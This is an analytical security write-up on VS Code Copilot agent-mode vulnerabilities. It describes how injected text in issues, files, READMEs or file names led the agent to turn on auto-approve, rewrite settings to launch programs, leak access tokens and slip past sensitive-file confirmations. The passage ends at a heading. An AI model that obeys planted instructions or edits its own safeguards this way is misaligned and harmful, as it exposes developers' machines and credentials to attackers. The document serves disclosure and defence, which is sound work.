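# Prompt injection to remote code execution in VS Code Copilot agent mode

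## Agent mode and the first reports of code execution

CVE-2025-55319 and CVE-2025-62222 are vulnerabilities that allowed text written by an attacker to make the Copilot agent in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, run the attacker's commands. Microsoft disclosed the first in September 2025 and the second on 11 November 2025. According to the official description given in stack.watch's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the second is a command injection flaw in the editor's Copilot Chat extension.

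Both vulnerabilities followed earlier reports about the same agent. Between May and August 2025, several researchers, mostly working independently, found ways to make it run code of their choice. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-53773 to what three of them reported. These first reports are hard to follow without some idea of how the agent works, and they provide background needed to follow the later vulnerabilities.

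### The agent loop

GitHub Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant, and the Copilot Chat extension adds it to VS Code as a chat panel. Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts code. Agent mode became available to testers in February 2025 and to ordinary users in April. In this mode, a language model reads and edits files, runs commands, reads the resulting errors and tries again in a loop.

The model has no direct access to the machine. It takes in text and returns text, and VS Code carries out any actions. When the user types a request, VS Code assembles a prompt. The VS Code team's *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) lists the prompt's parts: the user's query, a summary of how the workspace (the project folder open in the editor) is laid out, details of the machine (such as its operating system), and a description of every available tool. A tool is an action the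 editor can perform, with a name, a purpose and parameters. The file-reading tool, for instance, takes a path and a range of lines.

The model may then return a tool call, a structured request for VS Code to perform one of these actions. VS Code performs the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

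Michael Stepankin, a security researcher, traced one such cycle in GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published on 25 August 2025. A user asks what a GitHub issue, a post in a project's public bug tracker, is about. The model returns a call to fetch the issue. VS Code passes the call to GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and the server returns the issue's text. VS Code then queries the model again with the issue in the prompt, so whoever wrote the issue has written part of the model's input.

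### Why message roles do not protect the model

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user. VS Code labels each message it sends with a role. In the traffic that Stepankin captured with a local proxy, the roles were "system" for Copilot's standing instructions, "user" for the person's question, "assistant" for the model's earlier output, and "tool" for tool results. The user's words are meant to count as instructions and a tool's output as data. On the server, though, "all these messages are blended into a single text prompt for inference", as Stepankin wrote for GitHub.

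A language model computes each next word from all the preceding text, including the role labels. Training can make a model give less weight to a command that follows a "tool" label, but this is a tendency learned from examples, and no separate component enforces it. With a parameterised SQL query, by contrast, the database parses the query's structure before it fills in the values, so a value cannot become a command, whatever characters it contains. Prompts have no fixed grammar that would allow such a step. Stepankin saw the effect when he imitated Copilot's system prompt inside an issue and inserted an extra instruction in the middle. In his tests, models tended to treat the instruction as part of the real system prompt, although it had arrived under the "tool" label.

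Anything the agent reads could therefore carry an attacker's instructions. Stepankin used issues. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, used a source code file because that was easiest to test. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* lists web pages, issues and tool responses as alternatives. Rehberger also got the attack to work with invisible Unicode characters, but models often refused, and VS Code usually showed a warning about the characters.

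File names are a less obvious route for prompt injection. They reach the model through the workspace summary, before the agent has opened any file. The security company Tenable gave a file a name that asked AI assistants to read the file and follow its contents. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Claude Sonnet 4, in agent mode, did so even when the user had typed only a greeting. The method did not work on every attempt, and some later steps still needed the user's approval. Microsoft released no fix. It replied in October 2025 that it did not consider this a vulnerability, because Workspace Trust, the feature that lets users mark a folder as trusted or not, should cover it.

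### Which tools asked first

Models could not reliably separate instructions from data, so the main defence was to require the user's confirmation before VS Code ran a tool call. Each tool's developer decided whether it required confirmation. In mid-2025, according to Stepankin's assessment for GitHub, installing an extension or using any tool from an MCP server always required confirmation. Terminal commands also required it, but reading a file did not, because confirming every call was considered tedious.

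Microsoft's description of how agent mode handles edits differs from what researchers observed. Nikolic (2025), in *Agent mode*, wrote that every tool invocation "requires your approval (except for read-only built-in tools)". An edit is not read-only, yet when Rehberger tried the agent, he found that it could create and change files in the workspace without asking. Perhaps Nikolic counted the later choice to keep or undo an edit as approval. Nikolic's February post had promised only approval for the terminal and a way to undo edits.

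Some of the existing checks could be bypassed. The tool for fetching web pages skipped confirmation for a short list of trusted domains, but it matched the address against a text pattern instead of parsing it, so an attacker's address with a trusted name in the right place would pass. Stepankin used this to have the agent read a GitHub access token from a local file and send it to his own server. He then leaked the token through the Simple Browser, which was meant for previewing local websites but loaded outside addresses without confirmation. Both attacks began with a user asking about an issue and leaked the token without showing a confirmation or running any code. Microsoft later changed both tools to require confirmation before opening an unfamiliar address.

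Users could also turn confirmation off. In Visual Studio Code's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025), Microsoft let them remember an approval for a session, a workspace or the whole application, though not for the terminal. It also added an experimental setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, that approved every tool call in advance, and warned in the release notes that users would lose the chance to cancel destructive actions. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reported that in June a user complained online of clicking "Continue" like a full-time job, and that Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, recommended the setting.

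The setting was dangerous even to people who had never touched it, because VS Code would accept it from a file inside the workspace as well as from the user's own settings file. Workspace settings let a project carry its own configuration. Rehberger found that the workspace file could switch on auto-approve in an ordinary installation, without an experimental build. The agent could write to that file. In July Microsoft made another permission configurable from the workspace. Visual Studio Code's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025) introduced a list of terminal commands that could run without approval. The list was empty by default, and VS Code merged its entries from user and workspace settings.

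### Edits saved before review

When the agent changed a file, VS Code saved the new version to disk before showing the user the change with two buttons, "keep" and "undo", which make it look as if the user is reviewing the change before it happens. As Stepankin noted for GitHub, pressing "keep" did nothing. VS Code saved changes first because the agent works through several files in small steps, compiling and testing as it goes, which requires the changed files to be on disk.

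Saving an edit to source code before the user reviews it rarely matters much, because the code does nothing until somebody builds or runs it. But VS Code monitors its settings files and applies changes as soon as it detects them. If a change starts a program or removes a safeguard, it takes effect within moments, before the user has reviewed it. Pressing "undo" afterwards restores the file but doesn't stop the program.

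Stepankin and Rehberger each built a working attack on this gap. Both used the calculator as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program.

| Step | Who acts | What changes | Check that should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepankin, 1 | The user asks about an issue that the attacker wrote | The attacker's instructions join the conversation | The model's training to treat tool results as data |
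| Stepankin, 2 | The agent, through the edit tool | The user's own settings file now names a different program as the GitHub MCP server | Confirmation before an edit outside the workspace (missing) |
| Stepankin, 3 | VS Code | It reloads the settings and starts the named program | A request to trust the changed server (missing) |
| Rehberger, 1 | The user asks about a file that holds the attacker's text | The attacker's instructions join the conversation | The model's training to treat file contents as data |
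| Rehberger, 2 | The agent, through the edit tool | The workspace settings now turn on auto-approve | Confirmation before an edit to a settings file (missing) |
| Rehberger, 3 | The agent, through the terminal tool | The attacker's command runs | Terminal confirmation (present, but step 2 had disabled it) |

Stepankin's attack goes through an MCP server setting instead of the terminal tool. VS Code can start an MCP server with a command named in a settings file, so whoever controls that entry can make the editor launch a program. His issue told the agent to change the settings and then look up a second issue, which gave it a reason to use the server again. He considered this attack easier to notice than his two token leaks because the changed file was in plain view in the editor, but the calculator opened before he could respond or look at the edit.

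Rehberger's attack used the terminal, the most closely guarded tool, but first had the agent remove its safeguards. The agent would create the settings folder and file if the project had none, and the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Because the attack stayed inside the workspace, a rule against editing files elsewhere on the machine would have stopped Stepankin's version but not Rehberger's.

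Auto-approve was the most convenient target, but there were others. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he pointed to the workspace's task file, which defines commands for VS Code to run, and to the possibility of adding a fake MCP server. Later, in Embrace The Red, he added a target outside VS Code's settings. Developers often use several coding agents on one project, and those agents tend to keep their configuration in the project folder, so one agent could rewrite another's list of permitted commands. A patch for a single setting would leave the other targets exposed. Rehberger preferred that the agent not modify files until a human had approved the change. He noted that many other editors already did this by showing the diff first.

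### How the models of the time behaved

Stepankin reported that a tool's output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, among the strongest models then available in Copilot, into doing something other than what the user had asked. The models often ignored a plain malicious instruction, so he had to elaborate on it, for example by adding a condition that was true or referring to another part of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to him the best trained to resist, but he wrote that "even it can be reliably tricked".

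The reported reliability probably came partly from how VS Code called the models. It set the temperature, the parameter that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to 0, so the same prompt gives much the same answer each time. This helps with programming, but as Stepankin pointed out to GitHub readers, it also helps an attacker, who can refine an instruction on their own machine and expect it to work again. The victim's prompt will still differ somewhat because it includes the victim's files and question, and Tenable's mixed results with the same Claude model show that an attack was not certain to work.

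Stepankin did not report success rates or the number of failed attempts. His tests show that the attacks were possible against the models of spring 2025, but they are not enough to rank those models precisely or to estimate how often their replacements would follow the same injected instructions.

### The parallel reports and the August patch

Stepankin's test issues date from late May 2025. Rehberger reported his attack to Microsoft on 29 June, and a few weeks later Microsoft told him it was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it in June. Ari Marzouk found it in parallel, during a wider search that, according to The Hacker News (2025), uncovered more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools over six months. Because several people found the same weakness within weeks, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker could have found it too.

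In Vervier's version, described in Persistent Security's *Part III*, the instructions were in the README, the introductory file of an otherwise harmless project, and the user only had to clone the project and ask Copilot to review the code. The company reported success with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini. It added that changes to configuration files could also work in edit mode, where the model edits files but does not run commands by itself, and potentially in ask mode, which is for questions.

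Persistent Security also made the larger claim that the attack was "wormable". An agent that read the hidden instructions could copy them into other files and repositories, where the next developer's agent would read them. Rehberger made the same argument and called the result an AI virus. Persistent Security published a video in which the instructions spread from a submodule, a project nested within another, into the main repository, but it only promised a later demonstration of full self-replication. The comparison with Code Red and SQL Slammer, worms that spread between servers without human involvement, goes too far, because each hop here depended on a developer opening the infected project and running an agent on it. Developers do this routinely, though, and a popular project reaches many of them.

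Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August 2025, with a score of 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity rating. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) classed the flaw as command injection and credited Rehberger, Vervier and Marzouk. The attack was easy to carry out, required no privileges and could compromise the machine completely, but the score was lower because the code had to run locally and the user had to trigger it. Microsoft explained that "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location.

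Microsoft also judged exploitation "less likely". Vervier, who posts as marver, said vendors often claim this and promised a blog post to change it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sided more with Microsoft. Its assessment of 13 August, included in the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists no known exploitation and classifies the attack as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with talk of a worm. However, it rates the technical impact as total.

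The advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate and much older development environment, as affected, and gives version 17.14.12 as the fix. It does not list VS Code, in which Rehberger and Vervier demonstrated their attacks. Rehberger wrote that the August release had fixed his attack, but neither he nor Microsoft named the VS Code version with the fix.

VS Code's own changes are easier to trace for Stepankin's attack. Visual Studio Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), released on 7 August, made the editor ask whether the user trusted an MCP server the first time the server started after a change to its configuration. By the time Stepankin published, on 25 August, VS Code had also stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace. But only Insiders, the preview build, asked for confirmation before the agent edited configuration files inside the workspace. Visual Studio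 Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) brought that confirmation to ordinary users on 11 September.

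## CVE-2025-55319 and the confirmation for sensitive files

Microsoft published CVE-2025-55319 on 11 September 2025, the day VS Code 1.104 came out, and named that version as the fix. It described the flaw in one sentence. The release notes for 1.104 describe the changes to the agent in much more detail but do not mention the CVE.

### The public record

Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-55319 on 12 August, the same day it published CVE-2025-53773, the flaw that let the agent rewrite its own settings. The reservation date comes from *CVE-2025-55319 (GCVE-0-2025-55319)* (2025), a copy of the official record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. The affected versions run from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.104.0. The lower limit is probably a formality, since version 1.0.0 dates from 2016 and agent mode from 2025.

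Microsoft's advisory lists only VS Code as affected, although its title refers to "Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code" as if they were two products. The advisory doesn't mention Copilot, but "Agentic AI" almost certainly means Copilot's agent mode, which was the editor's built-in agent at the time.

Microsoft knew of no attacks and marked the flaw as not publicly disclosed, but judged exploitation "more likely". A month earlier it had judged exploitation of CVE-2025-53773 "less likely", and it did not explain the difference. On 13 September, CISA listed no known exploitation, rated the flaw not automatable and rated its technical impact total, the same assessment it gave CVE-2025-53773. CIRCL also shows a statistical forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System beside the record. On 30 May 2026, that forecast gave a 0.14% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

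### Finders without a write-up

Microsoft credits Tarek Nakkouch, Ruben Gutierrez of the broadcaster Sky, and Talon Uptain. Nakkouch's name appears twice, perhaps because he sent two reports. None of the three appears to have published an account of the attack. Nakkouch, a final-year computer science student in Casablanca, lists the vulnerability among 14 CVEs on his website, with a one-line title that gives no more detail than Microsoft's. The dbugs researcher profile *Talon Uptain* lists only this CVE.

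The exact attack chain is therefore unpublished, and outsiders do not know where the attacker's text was, which tool the agent used, or whether the user had to approve anything. heise's *Malicious code loophole in Microsoft Agentic AI and Visual Studio closed* said at the time that the details were unknown. VulDB's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code 1.99.1 Agentic AI command injection* lists the affected function and the malicious input as "unknown".

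Some pages about CVE-2025-55319 give more detail than anyone outside Microsoft and the finders seems to have had. ZeroPath's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated the day of the advisory, carries a notice that it is "completely AI-generated" and may contain errors. It points to assistants that can change the workspace settings file or run shell commands. That description fits Rehberger's published attack well and may also fit this one, but it is a guess. It also states that no version ranges or patch levels had been published, although Microsoft's advisory gives both.

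### Why the flaw has two scores

Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE records, scored it 9.8. The two assessments differ only in that Microsoft marked user interaction as required and NVD did not.

A CVSS base score for a flaw of this kind is the sum of an impact score and an exploitability score, rounded up to one decimal place. NVD and Microsoft both put impact at 5.9, because a successful attack can completely compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the machine's data. The exploitability score measures how easy the flaw is to exploit and is a product of several weights. The weight for user interaction is 0.85 if the attack needs no user and 0.62 if it does. With the other weights unchanged, exploitability comes to 3.9 for NVD and 2.8 for Microsoft. Before rounding, the totals are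 9.76 and 8.71.

Microsoft's score fits better. The CVSS factor concerns whether anyone other than the attacker must take part, and an agent does nothing until a developer prompts it. Both Stepankin's and Rehberger's attacks began with a user asking about an issue or a file. A score of 9.8 suits a flaw in an unattended server, which an attacker can exploit at any time. NVD may have relied on Microsoft's one-sentence description, which refers to code execution "over a network" and does not mention the user.

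"User interaction required" can still understate the risk. The victim may only have used the agent for its normal purpose, whereas the phrase suggests someone who opens a suspicious attachment. CVSS 3.1, which both organisations used, cannot record this difference. Version 4.0 distinguishes passive from active interaction, but *CVE-2025-55319* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the 4.0 score as pending.

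Other sources have repeated the higher figure anyway. OSV's *CVE-2025-55319* (2025), an entry in a database for open-source software, still showed 9.8 after an update in October 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2025-55319* also gives 9.8 and cites Microsoft for the claim that no user interaction is needed, although Microsoft recorded that it is required.

Microsoft also scored a similar flaw, CVE-2025-53773, at 7.8, one point lower than CVE-2025-55319, because it treated that attack as local and this one as coming over the network. Microsoft may have meant that in a network attack the agent fetches the attacker's text from an issue or a web page, while in a local attack the text is already in a project on the developer's disk. That would be a sensible distinction, but Microsoft has not said that this is what it meant.

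### What "AI command injection" means

Microsoft describes the flaw as "Ai command injection", and the record lists it as CWE-77 (command injection) in CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness. According to the definition VulDB reproduces, this weakness occurs when a product builds a command partly from outside input and passes it to another component without neutralising special elements that could change the command.

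Suppose a website asks for a file name and inserts it into a shell command. In many shells a semicolon separates commands, so a visitor who types a semicolon and then a second command gets both to run. The programmer can fix this by escaping the semicolon or by passing the file name to the program as a separate argument. Because the shell's grammar is fixed, the programmer can know in advance which characters to escape.

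The comparison holds for the path the attacker's text takes. In agent mode, outside text enters one component, which composes actions that another component carries out. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws the same parallel, tracing SQL injection, command injection and prompt injection to mixing data and code.

The term "special elements" doesn't fit prompt injection, because natural language has no character that turns a description into an order. A sentence asking for a change to a settings file may be a reasonable request in one issue and an attack in another. The difference depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user wanted, and neither can be determined from the text. Removing particular phrases doesn't help much, since an attacker can reword them.

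The label also obscures where the attacker's power comes from. Unlike the website in the example, agent mode is meant to run commands, and *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) points out that it runs them with the developer's own privileges. The command that reaches the terminal can be well formed, so a check for malformed input would not catch it.

This matters because readers may infer the fix from the label. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-55319* attributes the fix to "proper input sanitization", and Wiz blames the flaw on insufficient sanitisation. Microsoft's advisory and the release notes support neither claim, and both claims seem to be deduced from CWE-77. Microsoft also seems to use the phrase broadly. It appears in the title of an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's office programs, as listed in the references of *CAITLYN*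 (2026), a paper on defences against injection attacks.

In November 2025, Microsoft assigned another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-62453, to a different class, CWE-1426 (GCVE, 2025), which covers improper validation of generative AI output. That class would arguably have suited the September flaw better, because software can check a model's proposed actions even when it cannot determine whose instructions led to them.

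### What version 1.104 changed

The main security changes in VS Code 1.104 were checks of this kind. They made it harder for a misled model to act without the user's knowledge, though the model was still as easy to mislead as before.

The most important change was the confirmation for sensitive files, which required the agent to ask before editing dotfiles, common system folders or anything outside the workspace. A dotfile is a file or folder whose name begins with a dot, a convention for configuration. VS Code keeps a project's settings, tasks and MCP servers in a folder called `.vscode`, so the dotfile rule covered all three targets that Rehberger had named to Microsoft. It also covered other coding agents' configuration when stored in dotfiles. Users could change the list of protected files through a new setting, `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove`.

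For these files, the user now had to confirm a change before VS Code wrote it to disk. The summer's attacks had been possible because VS Code wrote changes before the user decided on them, and it still handled ordinary source files that way.

The second change concerned global auto-approve, the setting that let every tool call run without confirmation. The Visual Studio Code team wrote in its September release notes that users had been enabling it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some had turned it on because they wrongly believed that terminal auto-approve depended on it. The team renamed the setting from `chat.tools.autoApprove` to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and deliberately did not carry over the old value, which switched it off for everyone. Users who turned it on again would see what the team called a "deservedly scary-looking warning" the first time it was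 about to take effect.

The third change was to terminal auto-approve, a list of commands that could run without a prompt. A workspace's settings could extend this list. From version 1.104 the list had no effect until the user opted in through the Chat view, and organisations could disable the feature centrally. The editor also began showing which rule had approved a command and warning the user when the agent tried to download something with a common command-line tool.

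| Change in 1.104 | Step it interrupts |
|---|---|
| Confirmation before edits to dotfiles | Rehberger, step 2: the agent can no longer silently rewrite the workspace settings |
| Confirmation before edits outside the workspace | Stepankin, step 2: the agent can no longer silently rewrite the user's own settings |
| Global auto-approve renamed without migration | Rehberger, step 2: writing the old setting has no effect |
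| Warning at first use of global auto-approve | Rehberger, between steps 2 and 3: the user can back out before the command runs |
| Opt-in for terminal auto-approve | A variant of Rehberger's attack in which the agent adds the attacker's command to the permitted list |

The protections differ in strength. Renaming the setting defeats an attack written for the old name, but an attacker can find the new one in the release notes. The warning appears only the first time, so it would do little for a user who had already accepted it. The file confirmation is stronger because it doesn't depend on the name of any setting, but the user still has to read the request and understand why the change is dangerous. A smaller change in 1.104 may have helped users refuse suspicious edits by letting them skip a single tool call without abandoning the task.

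None of this prevents the first step of either attack, in which the attacker's text enters the conversation. Version 1.104 even added two more ways for that to happen. VS Code began to load AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, from the top folder of any workspace that contained one, and to include instructions from MCP servers in its base prompt. Both features are useful, but they let whoever writes a project or a server put instructions directly into the model's context.

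### Did the confirmation fix this CVE?

Microsoft has not said which change in 1.104 fixed CVE-2025-55319, but the confirmation for sensitive files is the best candidate. On 25 August, GitHub still described it as "coming soon" for ordinary users. It reached them in 1.104, the release that Microsoft names as the fix. The download link in Microsoft's advisory leads to the 1.104 release notes, where the team explains that an agent might "maliciously" modify configuration files, with immediate effects on the user's machine. The team does not name a vulnerability in that explanation, and neither does GitHub (2025), which calls the confirmation "an additional layer of safety" in its own summary of 1.104.

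The link is still an inference, though well supported, and it does not show that the finders used the attack published in August. Microsoft marked CVE-2025-55319 as not publicly disclosed, which would be odd if it were Rehberger's attack, since he had described that in detail a month before. The finders may have targeted a different configuration file or started from a different source of text, and a confirmation covering every dotfile would have stopped many such variants. Their attack could also have relied on the terminal's list of permitted commands, in which case the opt-in would have been the fix.

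## CVE-2025-62222 and the gaps in the confirmation

Microsoft published CVE-2025-62222 on 11 November 2025, two months after the confirmation for sensitive files reached the regular release of VS Code. The CVE had the same title and 8.8 score as the one in September, but this time Microsoft outlined how an attack would begin, and a separate advisory on GitHub explained how the agent could bypass the confirmation.

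### An issue as the agent's task

According to Microsoft's advisory, the attacker creates a GitHub issue in the victim's repository. The user must then "enable a particular mode" on the issue, which "would execute the issue's description" and let the attacker run code. Microsoft uses "execute" loosely here, because an issue is ordinary text that the agent treats as a request.

Microsoft did not name the mode, but it was almost certainly the one started by a button that GitHub had added to issue pages in April 2025, later labelled "Code with agent mode". According to GitHub's *VSCode Copilot agent mode in Codespaces* (2025), clicking the button opens a new Codespace in another browser tab and turns on agent mode there, "using the issue body as context". A Codespace is a development environment that GitHub hosts on a cloud virtual machine, with a copy of the repository already in place. Copilot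 then analyses the code and proposes changes, which the user can refine.

The button gives the attacker's text a better position than it had in the summer's attacks. In Stepankin's attack, the issue's text arrived as a tool result, so the model could compare it with the user's request. Someone who clicks the button types nothing, so the issue's description becomes the request, and a model trained to distrust tool results has no reason to distrust it. GitHub has not published which role label the description carries, but whatever the label, the model has no other task to compare it with. The model can still refuse a request that looks harmful, but it can judge only by the wording.

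Orca Security, a cloud security company, tested this with a harmless issue that asked for a dark mode and included a line telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, which Copilot did. Its researchers also pointed out that GitHub issues can contain comments that the web page does not display. A maintainer who reads an issue carefully before clicking may miss part of what Copilot will read.

Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue on most public repositories, so Microsoft scored the attack as needing no privileges. It marked user interaction as required because someone has to open the issue in agent mode.

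### A check that missed new files

VS Code was supposed to ask before the agent touched a settings file, so an attacker who reached the agent still had to get past that confirmation. In the GitHub advisory *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (GHSA-fvj9-444r-2v75), connor4312 (2025) reported that in Copilot Chat 0.32.4 and earlier, a prompt-injected agent could edit sensitive files without triggering the usual check. Version 0.32.5 fixed this by "ensuring created files are guarded similarly to modifications". The fix implies that the earlier check covered changes to existing sensitive files but let the agent create new ones without asking.

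Suppose a project already has a settings file in its `.vscode` folder, and text in an issue instructs the agent to add a line to that file. When the agent calls an edit tool, VS Code treats the file as sensitive and gives the user a chance to refuse before anything changes on disk.

If the project has no settings file, the agent creates one containing the same line requested in the issue. Before 0.32.5, VS Code could write the new file without a confirmation and then apply its settings. The user would have had a chance to refuse the same settings if the agent had been editing an existing file. From 0.32.5, the user should see a confirmation in both cases.

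Suitable targets would not have been hard to find, since many projects have no settings file and anyone can check whether a public project has one. Rehberger's August attack had already accounted for a missing settings file, though September's changes to auto-approve would still have hindered it.

Other settings could serve the same purpose. The Hacker News described attacks found by Marzouk that changed which program the editor starts for a routine job such as checking code. Once the agent points the setting at a malicious file, an ordinary editor feature runs it. Neither Microsoft nor connor4312 disclosed which setting the finder of CVE-2025-62222 used.

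The flaw was not limited to Codespaces. The GitHub advisory covers any agent mode chat that has taken in an attacker's instructions, and the affected component, the Copilot Chat extension, also runs on developers' own computers. A developer who asked a local agent about an issue containing such instructions could also have been exposed, with no virtual machine between the agent and their files. Updating only the editor was not necessarily enough, because the extension has its own version number.

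For people who could not update, connor4312 recommended keeping "untrusted input or context" out of the agent loop. This advice is sound but hard to follow when using the button, which exists to put an issue's text into that loop. Maintainers of public projects spend much of their time on issues that strangers wrote.

Microsoft again classed the flaw as command injection, and the CVE record also lists improper input validation. As in September, the labels give little indication of the fix, which extended a permission check to file creation.

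### What a Codespace protects

With the button, the attacker's commands run on GitHub's virtual machine instead of the developer's own computer. GitHub builds a new machine for each Codespace, gives it a separate network and blocks incoming connections from the internet. The commands can't reach personal documents, browser sessions or other projects on the developer's laptop unless the developer has brought them into the Codespace.

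Settings Sync, which copies a user's VS Code settings between machines, could let an attack cross this boundary. GitHub warns that it can carry malicious content to other devices. It is off by default for Codespaces opened in a browser, which is how the button opens them, but users can turn it on for repositories they trust.

The credentials inside the Codespace are much more exposed. Each time a Codespace starts, GitHub gives it a new access token, whose powers depend on the user's access to the repository:

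| User's access to the repository | What the token allows at first | Development secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Cloning the code | Not copied into the Codespace |
| Write | Reading and changing the repository | Available as environment variables |
| Write, with other repositories authorised | The same, plus the access granted to those repositories | Available as environment variables |

Programs in the Codespace can read environment variables, and the machine can make outgoing connections, so an attacker who runs a command there can read the credentials and send them elsewhere. A stolen token works only until it expires, but GitHub designed it to last through a typical working day. The secrets may include passwords or keys for other services, which do not necessarily expire with the token.

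Maintainers are the people most likely to click the button, because they handle issues routinely, and they also have write access. Someone with only read access has little reason to work on a stranger's issue and would receive a weak token. With a maintainer's token, an attacker could change the project's code, and the change could then reach everyone who downloads it. This may do more damage than a break-in on one laptop.

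Orca Security later demonstrated such a theft through the same button. Its researchers hid instructions in an issue and used a different technique to obtain the Codespace's token, with which they could take over the repository. SecurityWeek covered the attack under the name RoguePilot. GitHub worked with Orca on a fix, so it evidently did not consider the theft acceptable just because it happened inside a disposable machine.

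GitHub intentionally gives users full administrative access within their own Codespace. Its bug bounty program doesn't reward reports of that access unless someone can use it to reach another user's Codespace or GitHub's internal systems. This makes sense when the owner is giving the commands, but after a prompt injection, an outsider is using the owner's access without having crossed any boundary between machines.

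The advice to open only trusted repositories rests on a similar assumption. In separate research, Orca Security found that configuration files in a repository, including workspace settings, can start commands in a Codespace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Commands in GitHub Codespaces Enable RCE* noted that such commands can expose tokens and secrets. Microsoft replied to Orca that this was by design and that its controls on trusted repositories limited the risk. But maintainers have good reason to trust their own repositories, and with CVE-2025-62222 the dangerous file was not there when the maintainer opened the repository. The agent added it in response to an issue, which someone without write access could have written.

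### Why exploitation became "less likely"

Microsoft gave CVE-2025-62222 the same CVSS factors as September's flaw, so their scores match. But it changed its exploitation forecast from "more likely" to "less likely" and did not explain why. It again knew of no attacks or earlier public disclosure.

The route in Microsoft's advisory required opening a particular issue in a particular mode, and GitHub had launched the button as a preview. Those limits may have made an attack seem less practical, but they did not apply to ordinary agent chats, which the missing check also affected. In any case, the forecast is weak evidence of low risk because Microsoft published the attacker's starting point with it.

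On 12 November, CISA gave the flaw the same assessment as September's, including that the attack was not automatable. An attacker could use a script to file issues in thousands of repositories, but each attack would still require someone to start the agent.

### Three more flaws in the same protection

Microsoft disclosed two other ways around the sensitive-file protection on 11 November. Microsoft (2025) classed one of them, CVE-2025-62449, as path traversal and credited Philip Tsukerman of the security company CyberArk. According to connor4312's second advisory, GHSA-pv7g-9595-vx6g, the fix was to validate the paths the agent gives to edit tools.

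Path traversal is possible because the same location can be written as several different paths. For example, a path can enter one folder, go back up and then enter another. A check based only on the path's text may approve a path that seems harmless but leads the edit tool to a protected location. The usual remedy is to work out the final location before deciding whether it is sensitive. Tsukerman's exact path is not public, so his attack may not have worked this way.

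The GitHub advisory for CVE-2025-62449 lists 0.32.0 as the patched version in one field, but its text and Microsoft's advisory both give 0.32.5. It is safer to treat the later version as the patched one.

Both GitHub advisories describe remote code execution in the same words, but Microsoft called CVE-2025-62449 a security feature bypass and scored it 6.8, two points below CVE-2025-62222. Before rounding, about 1.5 points of the difference come from exploitability, because Microsoft assumed a local attacker who already had some privileges. The other 0.4 comes from the damage, which Microsoft rated slightly lower for availability. These assumptions may fit the attack Tsukerman reported, but a faulty path check is faulty wherever the agent read its instructions. If text in an issue could have made the agent use the same path, the lower score understates the risk.

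Less is public about CVE-2025-62453. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker with access to the repository places a malicious file in it and waits for a user to ask Copilot to review that file, which could then bypass the sensitive-file protection. Microsoft credited Lam Jun Rong of NUS Greyhats and scored the flaw 5.0, with a high impact on integrity but none on confidentiality or availability. It did not describe what the agent did after reading the file. The weakness class, improper validation of generative AI output, suggests that VS Code acted on model output without checking it properly.

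CVE-2025-64660 followed on 20 November. Microsoft first described it as a security feature bypass, and OpenCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) shows an initial score of 5.7. Five days later, Microsoft reclassified it as remote code execution and raised the score to 8.0. The fix stayed the same, but anyone who had postponed the update because of the first score had a reason to reconsider.

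In Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the attacker again places a file in the repository, and the user has to trust it and ask Copilot for help. According to The Hacker News's report on Marzouk's research, the injected agent then edits a workspace configuration file, which can hold settings for several project folders, and the new settings lead to code execution. VS Code approved edits to such files by default, so the user saw no confirmation and did not have to reopen the project.

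The September rule for dotfiles probably missed these files because their names normally start with the project's name, not a dot, and end in `.code-workspace`. Microsoft credited Marzouk, AmeenBasha M K and Tarek Nakkouch, as it had for the September flaw.

| CVE | How the agent got past the protection | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62222 | It created a sensitive file instead of changing one | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 | 8.8 |
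| CVE-2025-62449 | It used a path that the edit tools did not validate | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 | 6.8 |
| CVE-2025-62453 | Unpublished | VS Code 1.105.0 | 5.0 |
| CVE-2025-64660 | It edited a workspace configuration file that needed no confirmation | VS Code 1.106.2 | 8.0 |

### An anonymous finder and a later account

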